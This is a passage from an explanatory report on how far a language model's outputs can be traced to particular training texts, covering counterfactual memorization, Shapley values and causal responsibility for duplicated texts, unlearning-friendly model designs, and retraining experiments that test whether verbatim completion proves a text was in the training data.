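| Nearly identical reports on a book by Pope Benedict XVI, from two websites | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| Two versions of a report on an ice hockey game, with slightly different wording | 0.144 | 0.067 |
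| Two reports on a turkey recall, one with far more detail | 0.209 | 0.036 |

The two numbers in the top row have to match because the texts are identical. In lower rows, the articles share less wording, and the influence drops to about a sixth of the training article's own score. Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable relationship between the articles in pairs with an influence below 0.02.

Strong memorization did not guarantee strong influence. A document's largest influence on any held-out article dropped off at memorization scores above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these highly memorized documents were low-quality text that would not help a model predict anything else.

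These results are less striking than those for images, where Feldman and Zhang found that training on one photo could help a model with a different photo. Shared wording can usually explain the strong effects between articles. None of the pairs shows a model learning a fact from one article and using it to predict a differently worded one. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models might do this and suggested testing it with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles that say the same thing in different words.

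They also applied the measure to 24,576 articles that a larger model, Grover, had generated after training on all of RealNews. The strongest influences were about half as large as those on the held-out articles. The experiment tested how well the small models predicted Grover's articles, not what Grover would have written without a given document. A large influence would suggest a likely source for one of these articles, but confirming it would require retraining Grover without that document.

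### Larger models and fewer passes

Zhang and colleagues' models and datasets were already orders of magnitude smaller than those of the leading language models at the time of publication. Developers also usually train large models on most of their data only once, rather than 60 times as Zhang and colleagues did.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, applied the method to a larger model with a much smaller dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, a thousand times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. They computed the influence of every record on every other. For a record without near-duplicates, the most influential record had on average about nine times as much influence as the second most influential. In this setting, at least, it makes sense to name a single source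 for a unique text.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues scaled up the data instead. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of collections of up to 100 million C4 documents. To tell whether a model had trained on a document, they compared its loss on the document with the losses of IN and OUT models. This works only if training on a document changes its loss noticeably compared with the variation between runs.

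The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training document looks more like training data than a randomly chosen held-out document does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For models trained for one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for their size, the AUC was always below 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. Using 256 models for comparison instead of 128 made almost no difference. A second pass through the data had a much larger effect, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half as many documents.

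So a typical document that a model sees once probably has only a small effect on the finished model, and scores measured after 60 passes are a poor guide to the size of that effect. A minority of documents, such as those containing rare strings, could still have large effects that an average like this doesn't show.

### Estimates from one or two models

Retraining is impractical for the largest models, so researchers have looked for substitutes for the OUT models that take less computation, and some of these fail badly. Feldman and Zhang tried training one image classifier on all of CIFAR-100, then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, while full retraining had found 18,099. The other layers had already learned from every image, so none of the OUT models was really trained without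 the image in question.

Lesci and colleagues found a way to use a single training run. Pythia's developers saved a copy of each model, or *checkpoint*, every thousand steps, and published the order of the training data. This makes it possible to see how much better a model gets at predicting a batch after training on it. The trouble is that the model would have improved on the batch anyway, because it is improving at predicting text in general. To subtract this improvement, Lesci and colleagues used held-out texts that the model never trained on. Let Y(c, g) be the average performance at checkpoint *c* on the batch used at step *g*, and let Y(c, ∞) be the average performance on the held-out texts. The estimated effect is

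[Y(c, g) − Y(g − 1, g)] − [Y(c, ∞) − Y(g − 1, ∞)].

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the average loss on a batch is 3.00 just before the model trains on it and 2.80 at a later checkpoint, while the average loss on held-out texts falls from 3.10 to 2.98. The loss fell by 0.20 on the batch and by 0.12 on the held-out texts, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.08. Comparing only the losses at the later checkpoint would give 0.18, but 0.10 of that gap existed before the model trained on the batch.

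The method depends on two assumptions. The first, *parallel trends*, is that without training on the batch, the model's performance on it would have changed by the same amount as its performance on the held-out texts. The second is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. Together these are easier to satisfy than the simple comparison's assumption that the batch and the held-out texts come from the same distribution. That last assumption can fail if, for example, developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data.

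Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The immediate effect of training on a batch was stronger earlier in the run and tended to rise and fall with the learning rate, but the effects that lasted to the end of the first pass through the data were strongest for the final batches. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates at a high learning rate overwrite what the model learned before, and that less gets overwritten near the end, when the rate is low.

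Larger Pythia models memorized more and kept it longer, and the smallest showed no lasting effect. Hayes and colleagues found no such steady trend with size in their main experiment, but they trained larger models on more data, whereas the Pythia models all trained on the same data.

This method measures memorization in one actual model, which an average over hundreds of runs can't do, but it gives no score for a single text. Because the checkpoints were a thousand steps apart, Lesci and colleagues had to treat all the sequences from each thousand steps, about a million of them, as one group, and they estimated each group's average from a sample of 100. The method can therefore show how long memorization typically lasts, but not which page caused the model to learn the phone number. Even if the page with the number were in the sample, its effect would be averaged with those of 99 other sequences.

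*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* proposes a score for individual texts that needs only the finished model. It compares the probability the model gives a phrase after its original opening with the probability it gives the same phrase after openings taken from elsewhere in the training data. A stock phrase will be fairly probable after many openings. To test the score, the researchers retrained a small model without each of 50 passages in turn, and found that the score had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual scores. The score is therefore useful for filtering out common phrases, but it leaves about half of the variation in the counterfactual scores unexplained.

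Two models allow a much closer substitute. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split a dataset at random into two halves and train one model on each half in the same way. For any text, the model trained on the half containing it is the IN model, and the other is the OUT model. The score is the difference between the two models' average log-probabilities for the tokens of interest, such as the digits of a phone number. Averaged over all possible splits and seeds, this score equals counterfactual memorization for models trained on half of the data, with log-probability in place of accuracy, so a single pair gives an unbiased estimate.

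An estimate from one IN model and one OUT model is also noisy. Its standard error would be 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14, compared with 0.012 in the invented example with 400 models. A gap of 0.50 would still stand out, but a gap of 0.10 would not.

Averages over many texts are more reliable, especially when they include texts from both halves. If one model is better overall, scores rise for the half it was trained on and fall for the other half, so the advantage roughly cancels out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used such averages, along with other measures, to study models fine-tuned on student essays, job applications and medical cases. Memorization of sensitive details kept rising after the models had stopped improving on new data, and leveled off after roughly ten times as many passes as that improvement had lasted. Zhang and colleagues' models stopped improving after about five passes and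 trained for 60, so if pretraining behaves similarly, their scores may be near the maximum for those models.

The estimate is unbiased only if both models train the same way. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also use the second model to reduce memorization, by penalizing the first whenever it gives a token a much higher probability than the second does. With that penalty, the gap between the two models no longer estimates the effect of including a text.

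## The view that repeated texts are joint causes

When a text has many copies, each copy's counterfactual memorization is close to zero. One view is that the copies together caused the model to learn the text, and that removing them one at a time can't reveal this. Another is that none of them caused the model to learn it.

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, reach the skeptical conclusion about image generators. They trained 24 generators, each on between 256 and 162,770 images. Each generator was an ensemble of smaller models trained on different parts of the data, so they could remove an image, a person or an artist by switching off every smaller model trained on it. The more images a generator had trained on, the less its pictures changed after any single removal. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if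 removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". If the same is true of every other piece, he adds, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

An experiment in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) shows how this argument can go wrong. The researchers built an image generator from which they could remove whole sets of training pictures. For each of two invented characters, they gave it two nearly identical sets. The generator drew the requested character in 75% of its pictures with both sets in place, 73% with one set removed, 76% with the other removed, and 0% with both removed.

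The generator needed at least one of the two sets to produce its pictures, so the pictures depended on them together. But either set was enough without the other, so by Dai's test neither affected the output. This is overdetermination, as with the two assassins whose bullets strike at the same time.

### A vote that no single ballot decided

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to grade causes in such cases. They start with an election in which Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had switched, Mr. B would still have won by 10 to 1, so by the simple test no single vote caused the victory.

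Their definition, which builds on earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl, applies the simple test under a *contingency*, meaning that some other facts may change first. If five other people had voted for Mr. G, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the six remaining votes for Mr. B would have been decisive. All eleven votes therefore count as causes. (The full definition has further conditions, which stop irrelevant events from qualifying.)

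The degree of responsibility measures how far a cause was from being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on the cause. In the 11–0 vote, N is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, N is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. If the vote had been 1001–0, the figure would have been 1/501. Something that isn't a cause at all has a responsibility of 0.

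The same calculation works for training data. If a text has ten copies and any one is enough for the model to learn it, the other nine must be removed before the remaining copy makes a difference, so each has a responsibility of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. A component with a responsibility of 1/3 has backups, and the system survives the failure of any two such components. Likewise, if each copy of a text has a responsibility of 1/10, deleting nine copies won't be enough to make the model forget it.

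These numbers are not shares, because they don't have to add up to 1. The eleven responsibilities in the 11–0 vote add up to 11/6, and the six in the 6–5 vote add up to 6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note that the measure doesn't distinguish the only voter in a 1–0 election from a winning voter in a 100–99 election, since both votes were decisive. They suggest the Shapley value as a remedy.

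### Shares that add up, and the removal of whole groups

The *Shapley value* comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide what a group of players earn together. *Data Shapley* (2019) applied it to training data as a replacement for leave-one-out comparisons. Suppose the training texts arrive one at a time in random order, and after each arrival someone trains a model on everything so far. A text's Shapley value is the average improvement that its arrival brings, over all possible orders. For a dataset D of *n* texts, with v(S) standing for the performance of a model trained on the subset S,

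φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain text *i*. The factor in front is the probability that the texts arriving before *i* are exactly those in S.

If a text has *k* copies and any one is enough, the first copy to arrive brings the whole improvement. Each copy comes first in 1/*k* of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/*k*. In elections, the only voter in a 1–0 result gets 1 and each winning voter in a 100–99 result gets 1/100, the distinction Chockler and Halpern wanted. In the 11–0 vote, each voter gets 1/11, compared with a responsibility of 1/6.

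Group removal doesn't divide the credit at all. For a set of texts G, it measures

v(D) − v(D without G),

which is a leave-one-out comparison with the whole set in place of the single text. The experiment with the duplicated characters was a group removal of two sets of pictures.

### What the measures give for *k* copies

A simple example, invented for this report, shows how far these measures can differ. The data contains *k* identical copies of a text. A model scores 1 on the text if it trained on at least one copy, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter samples subsets of the data, including each copy independently with probability *r*.

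The counterfactual memorization of one particular copy then follows in three steps:

1. The IN models trained on this copy, so they all score 1.
2. An OUT model scores 0 only if its subset also lacks the other *k* − 1 copies. The probability of that is (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹, so the OUT models average 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹.
3. The gap between the two averages is (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹.

With *r* = 0.25, the fraction used for the RealNews models, the results are as follows:

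| Copies | Counterfactual memorization of one copy | Leave-one-out | Responsibility and Shapley value | Removal of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

All of the measures agree about a unique text, such as the phone number, but they disagree as soon as there is a second copy. A text with ten copies scores 0.075, less than half the average for RealNews articles, although every model trained on at least one copy has learned the text perfectly. The real models showed the same tendency, with a correlation of −0.39 between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates.

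The score also depends on the experimenter's choice of *r*. With *r* = 0.7, as in Feldman and Zhang's image experiments, a text with five copies would score 0.008 instead of 0.32. As *r* approaches 1, the score approaches the leave-one-out result, which is 0 for any repeated text. A counterfactual memorization score for a repeated text therefore means little without the sampling fraction. Averaging (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹ over all values of *r* from 0 to 1 removes this dependence and gives exactly 1/*k*, the Shapley value.

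### When one copy is not enough

Sometimes a model has to see a text several times. Carlini and colleagues' translation model, for instance, needed four copies of a canary. Suppose that a model learns a text only if it trains on at least *t* copies. An IN model then needs *t* − 1 of the other copies, and an OUT model needs *t* of them. A particular copy makes a difference only when a subset contains exactly *t* − 1 of the others, so that this copy is pivotal, like the sixth vote in a 6–5 election. The probability of that is

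C(k − 1, t − 1) × rᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − r)ᵏ⁻ᵗ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. With *t* = 1, the formula reduces to (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹. For a text that takes five exposures to learn, with *r* = 0.25, it gives these results:

| Copies | Counterfactual memorization of one copy | Leave-one-out | Responsibility | Shapley value | Removal of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
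| 17 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.02 | 1 |

With only five copies, a model trained on all the data needs every copy to learn the text, so a leave-one-out comparison finds the largest possible effect. Subset sampling detects almost none of this effect, because a random quarter of the data contains the other four copies only 0.4% of the time. With fifty copies, nearly every subset contains more than enough, so a single copy again makes little difference. The score peaks in between, when a subset contains an average of *t* − 1 other copies. Here that happens with 16 other copies, since a quarter of 16 is four.

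A score near zero can therefore mean that there were too few copies for the sampled models to learn the text, as with five copies, where both the IN and the OUT models almost always fail. It can also mean that there were so many copies that each was redundant, as with fifty, where both almost always succeed.

Responsibility and the Shapley value are identical when one copy is enough, but they differ when five are needed. Making one of 17 copies pivotal requires removing 12 others, which leaves five, so its responsibility is 1/13. Its Shapley value is still 1/17, because each copy is equally likely to be the fifth added.

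Real learning is more gradual than this, and a model can be partly right about a text. The number of copies needed probably also depends on the number of passes through the data. The RealNews models trained on each copy 60 times, so a single copy may often have been enough. A threshold above one copy is more plausible for a large model that goes through its data once.

### Copies that arrive too late

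This section has so far treated the copies as interchangeable, but a training run processes them in order. Early copies can therefore preempt later ones, and the loss function can be used to measure by how much.

A language model computes a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If *p* is the probability it gives to the correct next token, the loss, called *cross-entropy*, is −ln *p*. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is *p* − 1, so a training step pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor falls from 0.99 at *p* = 0.01 to 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. The downward pushes on the wrong tokens' scores also add up to 1 − *p*, so they shrink too as *p* rises.

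To see what this does to a series of copies, suppose that a token starts with a probability of 1%, and that each copy raises its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 4 × (1 − *p*). (The step size of 4 is invented.)

| Copies seen | Probability of the correct token | Loss | Drop in loss from the latest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 | – |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
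| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The first copy accounts for 78% of the total drop in loss. Without it, the other three would still have brought the loss down to 0.08, so leaving it out raises the final loss by only 0.02. Leaving out the last copy raises it by the same amount, while removing all four raises it by 4.54. A leave-one-out comparison therefore can't distinguish the first copy, which lowered the loss the most, from the last, which barely lowered it.

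Someone asking about one finished model could reasonably say that it learned the text from the first copy, just as people say that Suzy broke the bottle. Chockler and Halpern's definition can give the same answer, but only if the description of the case includes whose rock hit the bottle. If the description includes only who threw, the definition counts both Suzy and Billy as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the description as an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which description fits the facts. For training data, the description would have to include the order of the batches to single out the first copy.

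The order is usually random, though, so a different copy can come first with another seed. If the first copy always caused all of the learning, then over many shuffles each of *k* copies would be the cause in 1/*k* of the runs, which is its Shapley value. So it can be true both that the first copy caused a particular model to learn the text and that each copy has a share of 1/*k* under the training procedure.

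Forgetting complicates this, because 1 − *p* rises again as the model loses what it learned. In the Pythia models, the final batches had the strongest lasting effects, so in long training runs the most recent copy may matter more for the finished model than the first.

### Why single scores miscount a group

Many attribution methods score each training text separately and add the scores to estimate the effect of a whole set. *Influence functions*, the best-known family, are usually used this way. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training text counted slightly less.

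For repeated texts, the sum of the individual effects can be smaller or larger than the joint effect. When any one of ten copies is enough, the ten leave-one-out effects add up to 0, although removing all ten copies has an effect of 1. If all five of five copies are needed, the sum is 5 and the joint effect is 1. Counterfactual memorization has the same problem. With *r* = 0.25 and one copy sufficient, the scores add up to 1.5 for two copies, about 1.6 for five and 0.75 for ten.

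Measurements on the duplicated characters show the undercount in a real model. Removing one of the two sets raised the generator's loss on its own pictures by 4.7 thousandths, and removing the other raised it by 4.6. Removing both raised it by 13 thousandths, well above the 9.3 from adding the two separate increases.

Applying the definition of responsibility directly to the training process is also impractical. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, note that researchers have mostly used it for small problems with outcomes they can list, such as two people throwing rocks, and that training a deep model is far more complex. They ask instead how a model would behave if an entire stage of its training, such as fine-tuning, had not happened. This is a group removal, but to avoid retraining, they estimate its effect by adding up the approximate effects of the stage's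 individual steps. The sum leaves out interactions between those steps, so it is least reliable when one step would have made up for the absence of another.

Even the ranking of similar texts can be mostly noise. *SCARV* (2026) scored the examples in several language datasets repeatedly with different seeds. On one dataset of sentence pairs, with training loss as the score, the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.33. Taking the median over five seeds raised the correlation to 0.63, and also pooling the scores of near-duplicates raised it only to 0.64. Neither step makes one copy's score a measure of the copies' joint effect.

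A more direct response is to score sets of texts as sets. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without a set S. Their measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, written H, and the score is

information loss = H(prediction, given D without S) − H(prediction, given D).

A trained network gives one fixed answer with no measure of uncertainty, so Tailor and colleagues approximate it with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every prediction a variance. The information loss is then half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance without S to the variance with S.

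An example with invented numbers shows how this works for two copies of a text. Suppose the prediction has a variance of 1 without either copy, and each copy acts like a measurement with an error variance of 0.01. The variance is then 1/101 with one copy and 1/201 with both. Removing one copy loses ½ ln(201/101) ≈ 0.34 nats of information, and removing both loses ½ ln 201 ≈ 2.65. The score for the pair is nearly eight times the score for either copy, so it shows their joint effect even though removing just one copy makes little difference.

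The right set is hard to find because the number of possible sets is enormous. Tailor and colleagues build a set one example at a time, but this procedure isn't guaranteed to produce a good result for information loss. They also offer a substitute measure, *information gain*, which is how much uncertainty a set would remove if the model trained only on that set. For information gain, the same procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

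They tested the scores by removing the selected examples, retraining, and checking whether the model now got a test example wrong. On two image datasets, removing the examples their methods picked caused more errors than removing those picked by older methods, though one older method came close on one dataset. On a small language dataset, an influence-function method was better when they removed only a few examples.

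In another test they planted a joint cause by adding a small pattern to 1% of the training images and changing their labels, with fifty altered images for each of ten classes. The model learned to mislabel any image with the pattern. When they searched for the fifty images behind such an error, information loss found all of them, while two influence-based methods found 6% and 1%. However, searching for training images that the model represented similarly to the mislabeled one found 98.5%. The test therefore shows that influence-based scores can miss a joint cause almost completely, but it is weaker evidence that information loss tracks causes rather than resemblance.

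### Models built for removal

All of these scores are estimates. Researchers can instead design a model so that removing part of its training data takes little compute, and then measure joint effects by removing groups of texts.

Murata and colleagues start with a pretrained image generator, which they leave unchanged, and train a small add-on for each source of data, such as one artist's pictures. A rule combines the add-ons when someone requests an image. They prove that discarding an add-on gives exactly the model that would have resulted without its source, provided that three conditions hold:

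- The shared settings, including the pretrained generator, are the same whichever sources are present.
- Each add-on depends only on its own source, the shared settings and its own random seed.
- The rule for combining add-ons uses only those that are present.

The last condition is easy to break. If developers train a selector on all the sources to decide which add-ons to use, the selector retains traces of a source even after they discard that source's add-on. When Murata and colleagues met the conditions, they tried 72 removals with each of seven combining rules, and the outputs always matched those of a separately assembled model bit for bit.

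This design makes all 2,048 possible subsets of the eleven sources available without retraining, so researchers can compute joint effects and Shapley values from actual removals. But the guarantee doesn't cover what the pretrained generator had already learned, and all the sources in these experiments were synthetic.

Dai and Gifford's ensembles also allow exact removal, and the design permits removing several items at once. But removing more data means switching off more of the smaller models, so the remaining ensemble is smaller than one trained from scratch without that data.

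For language models, the nearest equivalent is approximate. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. In certain layers, every article used 500 shared neurons plus its own selection of 100 "sink" neurons from a pool of 8,000. To remove an article, they switched off its sinks.

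The design relies on preemption inside the network. Training on other articles constantly interferes with what the shared neurons learn, but only a few of those articles interfere with any given sink, so a fact that appears in only one article is learned first in that article's sinks. The model then predicts the fact well, which makes 1 − *p* small, so further training does little to store it in the shared neurons. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the shared neurons instead.

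When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. A model retrained without the article showed the same pattern. Some facts found only in that article survived in both models, apparently because the models could infer them from other text.

This design is better suited to removing one article than to removing a repeated fact. Switching off the sinks of every article that states the fact would probably not erase it, because much of it is stored in the shared neurons. Developers can define a larger source, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they treated all seven Harry Potter books as one, but only before training. How to handle a request that doesn't match a predefined source is still an open problem.

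### Whether shares of credit are only a convention

A skeptic can accept all of this and still object to dividing the credit among the copies. If one copy in the 17-copy example has a responsibility of 0.077 and a Shapley value of 0.059, no further retraining could show which number is right, because both summarize the same experiments.

Defenders of the Shapley value reply that it is the only measure that meets four conditions: texts that never help get nothing, texts that always help equally get equal shares, values for separate test cases add up, and the shares sum to the total. This argument works only if one accepts all four. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) points out that many other measures qualify without the last condition, and that they can rank data just as well. In the model with *k* copies, the counterfactual memorization score for each value of *r* is one of these measures.

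Equal shares can also look unfair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a company that copies an entire dataset and sells the result as part of a package. The copies are as useful as the originals, so the Shapley value gives the company half of the credit even though it added nothing. Courts don't always divide responsibility equally. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each a responsibility of 1/2. But they note that under a common American doctrine, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy, not just $50, if Billy is broke. They also say that one can't call such definitions of responsibility right or wrong, only more or less useful.

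The objection refutes any claim that a copy's share is a fact about training in the way that a model's loss is. It doesn't show that the copies had no effect, or that their joint effect is a matter of convention. Once the training procedure and the measure of performance are fixed, it is a fact that models learn the text from any one of ten copies but don't learn it when all ten are missing. Similarly, the formula 1/(N + 1) in the definition of responsibility is a choice, but experiments can measure N, the number of other copies that would have to be removed before this one made a difference.

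The choice of summary depends on its purpose. An engineer who has to erase a text needs to know the effect of removing all the copies together, and a share of 1/10 is useful mainly as a warning that nine other copies exist. A company that pays for its training data needs amounts that sum to a budget, so it has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

The copied dataset also shows that "without the original" can mean two things. If someone leaves the original out of the training data, the model can still learn the text from the copy, so the two look like equal causes. If nobody had ever written the original, there would be no copy either, and the model would not have learned the text. Retraining experiments usually test only the first case, while an author asking for payment may well mean the second.

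## Does reproducing a text prove the model was trained on it?

The verbatim view claims only that if a model reproduces a text, it was trained on some copy of it. In their study of memorized books, Cooper and colleagues argue that extracting a text demonstrates memorization, and that "memorization implies membership" in the training data. This inference assumes that a model trained without the text would almost never produce it. Researchers can test this by removing the text from the training data, training a new model, and checking whether the new model still completes the text.

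### Removing passages and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this for many passages at once:

1. They trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models used the architecture of GPT-2 and had between 304 million and 2.8 billion parameters.
2. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and kept the passages where greedy decoding produced exactly the next 25 tokens. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages.
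3. They deleted all of these passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and gave it the same prompts.

The weakest filter deleted only exact matches of the full 50 tokens. Stricter filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages. These were the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters:

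| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training tokens deleted | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact match) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The other sizes gave similar figures. After exact removal, the new model still completed 43% of longer passages, tested with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token completion. These are the standard lengths in extraction tests.

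Liu and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on the exactly filtered data five times. Each run completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the original passages, but the passages varied, and only about 23% were completed in all five runs. The second run completed about 82% of the passages that the first had completed, so training noise alone can make a model lose nearly a fifth of its completions. A model retrained on the full data would presumably also have failed on some of the original passages, so the deletions probably caused less than the full 60% loss.

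### What the models could still complete

After exact copies were removed from the training data, the model still reproduced some passages, including the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The remaining data contained near-duplicates of it, including one without the comma after "prosecutions" and one that replaced a few words with an ellipsis. A single different token is enough for the exact-match filter to miss a copy.

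Many other survivors came from templates. A genealogy site, for example, uses the same paragraph for every surname. A model can learn the paragraph from pages about other families and copy the surname from the prompt.

Most of the texts that remained after the strictest filter were patterns that a model could continue without having seen the particular page, such as the ten times table, alphabetical indexes and repeated headings. One remaining text was a numbered list of US presidents with their years in office, which looks more like a set of facts than a pattern. The model may have learned those facts from lists in other formats.

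Liu and colleagues found no "creative generalization", meaning completions that went beyond reconstructing similar texts or continuing recognizable patterns. Because the search took a lot of computation, they looked for near-duplicates in the training data for only six randomly chosen survivors, and found some for all six. Three rougher checks, including asking another language model to judge whether each completion was a simple pattern, showed that a larger share of completions were simple patterns as the filters became stricter. The evidence is reasonable for models of this size, but much larger models might be capable of creative generalization.

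*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. The 31 digits look random, but a model that can multiply reliably could work them out without ever having seen them.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on altered versions of unseen texts and got them to complete the originals word for word.

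The retraining results partly support the argument that training on a near-duplicate amounts to training on the text. The 10-token filter deleted only 1.6% of the data, yet 97% of the completions disappeared. So when one of these models reproduced a passage, its training data almost always contained closely related wording.

But this reply needs a rule for what counts as a near-duplicate, and none of the four filters provides a good one. The exact filter misses a copy with one comma removed. The 5-token filter matches nearly a third of the training data to at least one of the passages, though the share for any single passage would be far smaller, and the new model still completed 1,652 of the passages. A looser rule also weakens the conclusion. If a page about one surname counts as a copy of a page about another, then reproducing the paragraph shows only that the model trained on that website's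 template.

### A replication inside a larger training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-removal experiment with a newer model and about six times as much data. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. Training took 15 days on eight high-end processors, so they ran ten experiments in the same run, which together modified 1.8% of the tokens. One experiment added texts about fictional entities, and another added canaries. For the removal experiment, they replaced the training sequences that contained any of 1,000 memorized passages.

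The new model started with the same parameters as the original and, apart from the experiments, trained on the same batches in the same order. The original was therefore the IN model for the removed passages, and the new one was the OUT model. The two performed almost equally well overall, with accuracies of 55.5% and 55.2% on benchmark questions that the experiments did not involve.

Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect one another's results. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model and trained it for 100 more steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the total. They then measured the outcomes of the other experiments, and repeated this for each experiment. They found no significant interactions. They couldn't check the removal experiment this way, because it requires the passages to be absent from the start and the model had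 already been trained on them. They did search the other experiments' data to make sure it didn't contain the removed passages.

The new model completed 74.4% of the 1,000 removed passages (an appendix gives the figure only as above 60%), well above the 40% that Liu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues deleted every passage their model had completed, including many that resembled one another, while Bordt and Pawelczyk deleted only a sample. Another is that many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other boilerplate, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions. The replication confirms that models often complete a passage after its exact copies are removed, but it didn't test the stricter filters.

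### An estimate without retraining

The score in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* needs only the finished model. It splits each passage into a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*, and starts from Bayes' rule:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p).

The left side is the probability that the model writes the suffix after its original prefix, which is what extraction tests measure. It can be high because P(s) is high, meaning that the suffix is common whatever comes before it. For instance, a model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. It can also be high because P(p | s) / P(p) is high, meaning that the suffix is closely tied to this particular prefix. The metric treats only the second case as memorization. Dividing both sides by P(s) isolates it:

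P(s | p) / P(s) = P(p | s) / P(p).

The researchers estimate P(s) by averaging the suffix's probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. A passage counts as *prior-aware memorized* if both P(s | p) and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) are above chosen thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suffix has a probability of 0.2 after its original prefix. The ratio is only 4 if the suffix's average probability after random prefixes is 0.05, but 20,000 if that average is 0.00001.

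The researchers applied this test to two families of open models, Llama and OPT. Among the passages that extraction tests would count as memorized by the largest models, 55% to 90% failed. The failure rate was highest when the suffix was a four-token name, often of a politician, celebrity or country. In a separate set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

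If the model would have produced these passages without training on them, then most of what extraction tests count as memorization would not depend on training on those texts, but the evidence that it would have produced them is weak. The main check on the metric was its correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, measured on 50 passages ending in names and a model with 124 million parameters. With so few passages, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.83.

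Even 0.71 may be flattering, because the two scores have a term in common:

counterfactual score = log P(s | p) in the IN model − log P(s | p) in the OUT model

prior-aware score = log P(s | p) in the IN model − log P(s) in the IN model

Even if the three quantities behind the scores were unrelated and varied equally, the scores would have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that random prefixes can substitute for an OUT model. A second experiment, with more than 350 small models and artificial near-duplicates, also found a strong correlation, but between averages over 25 texts.

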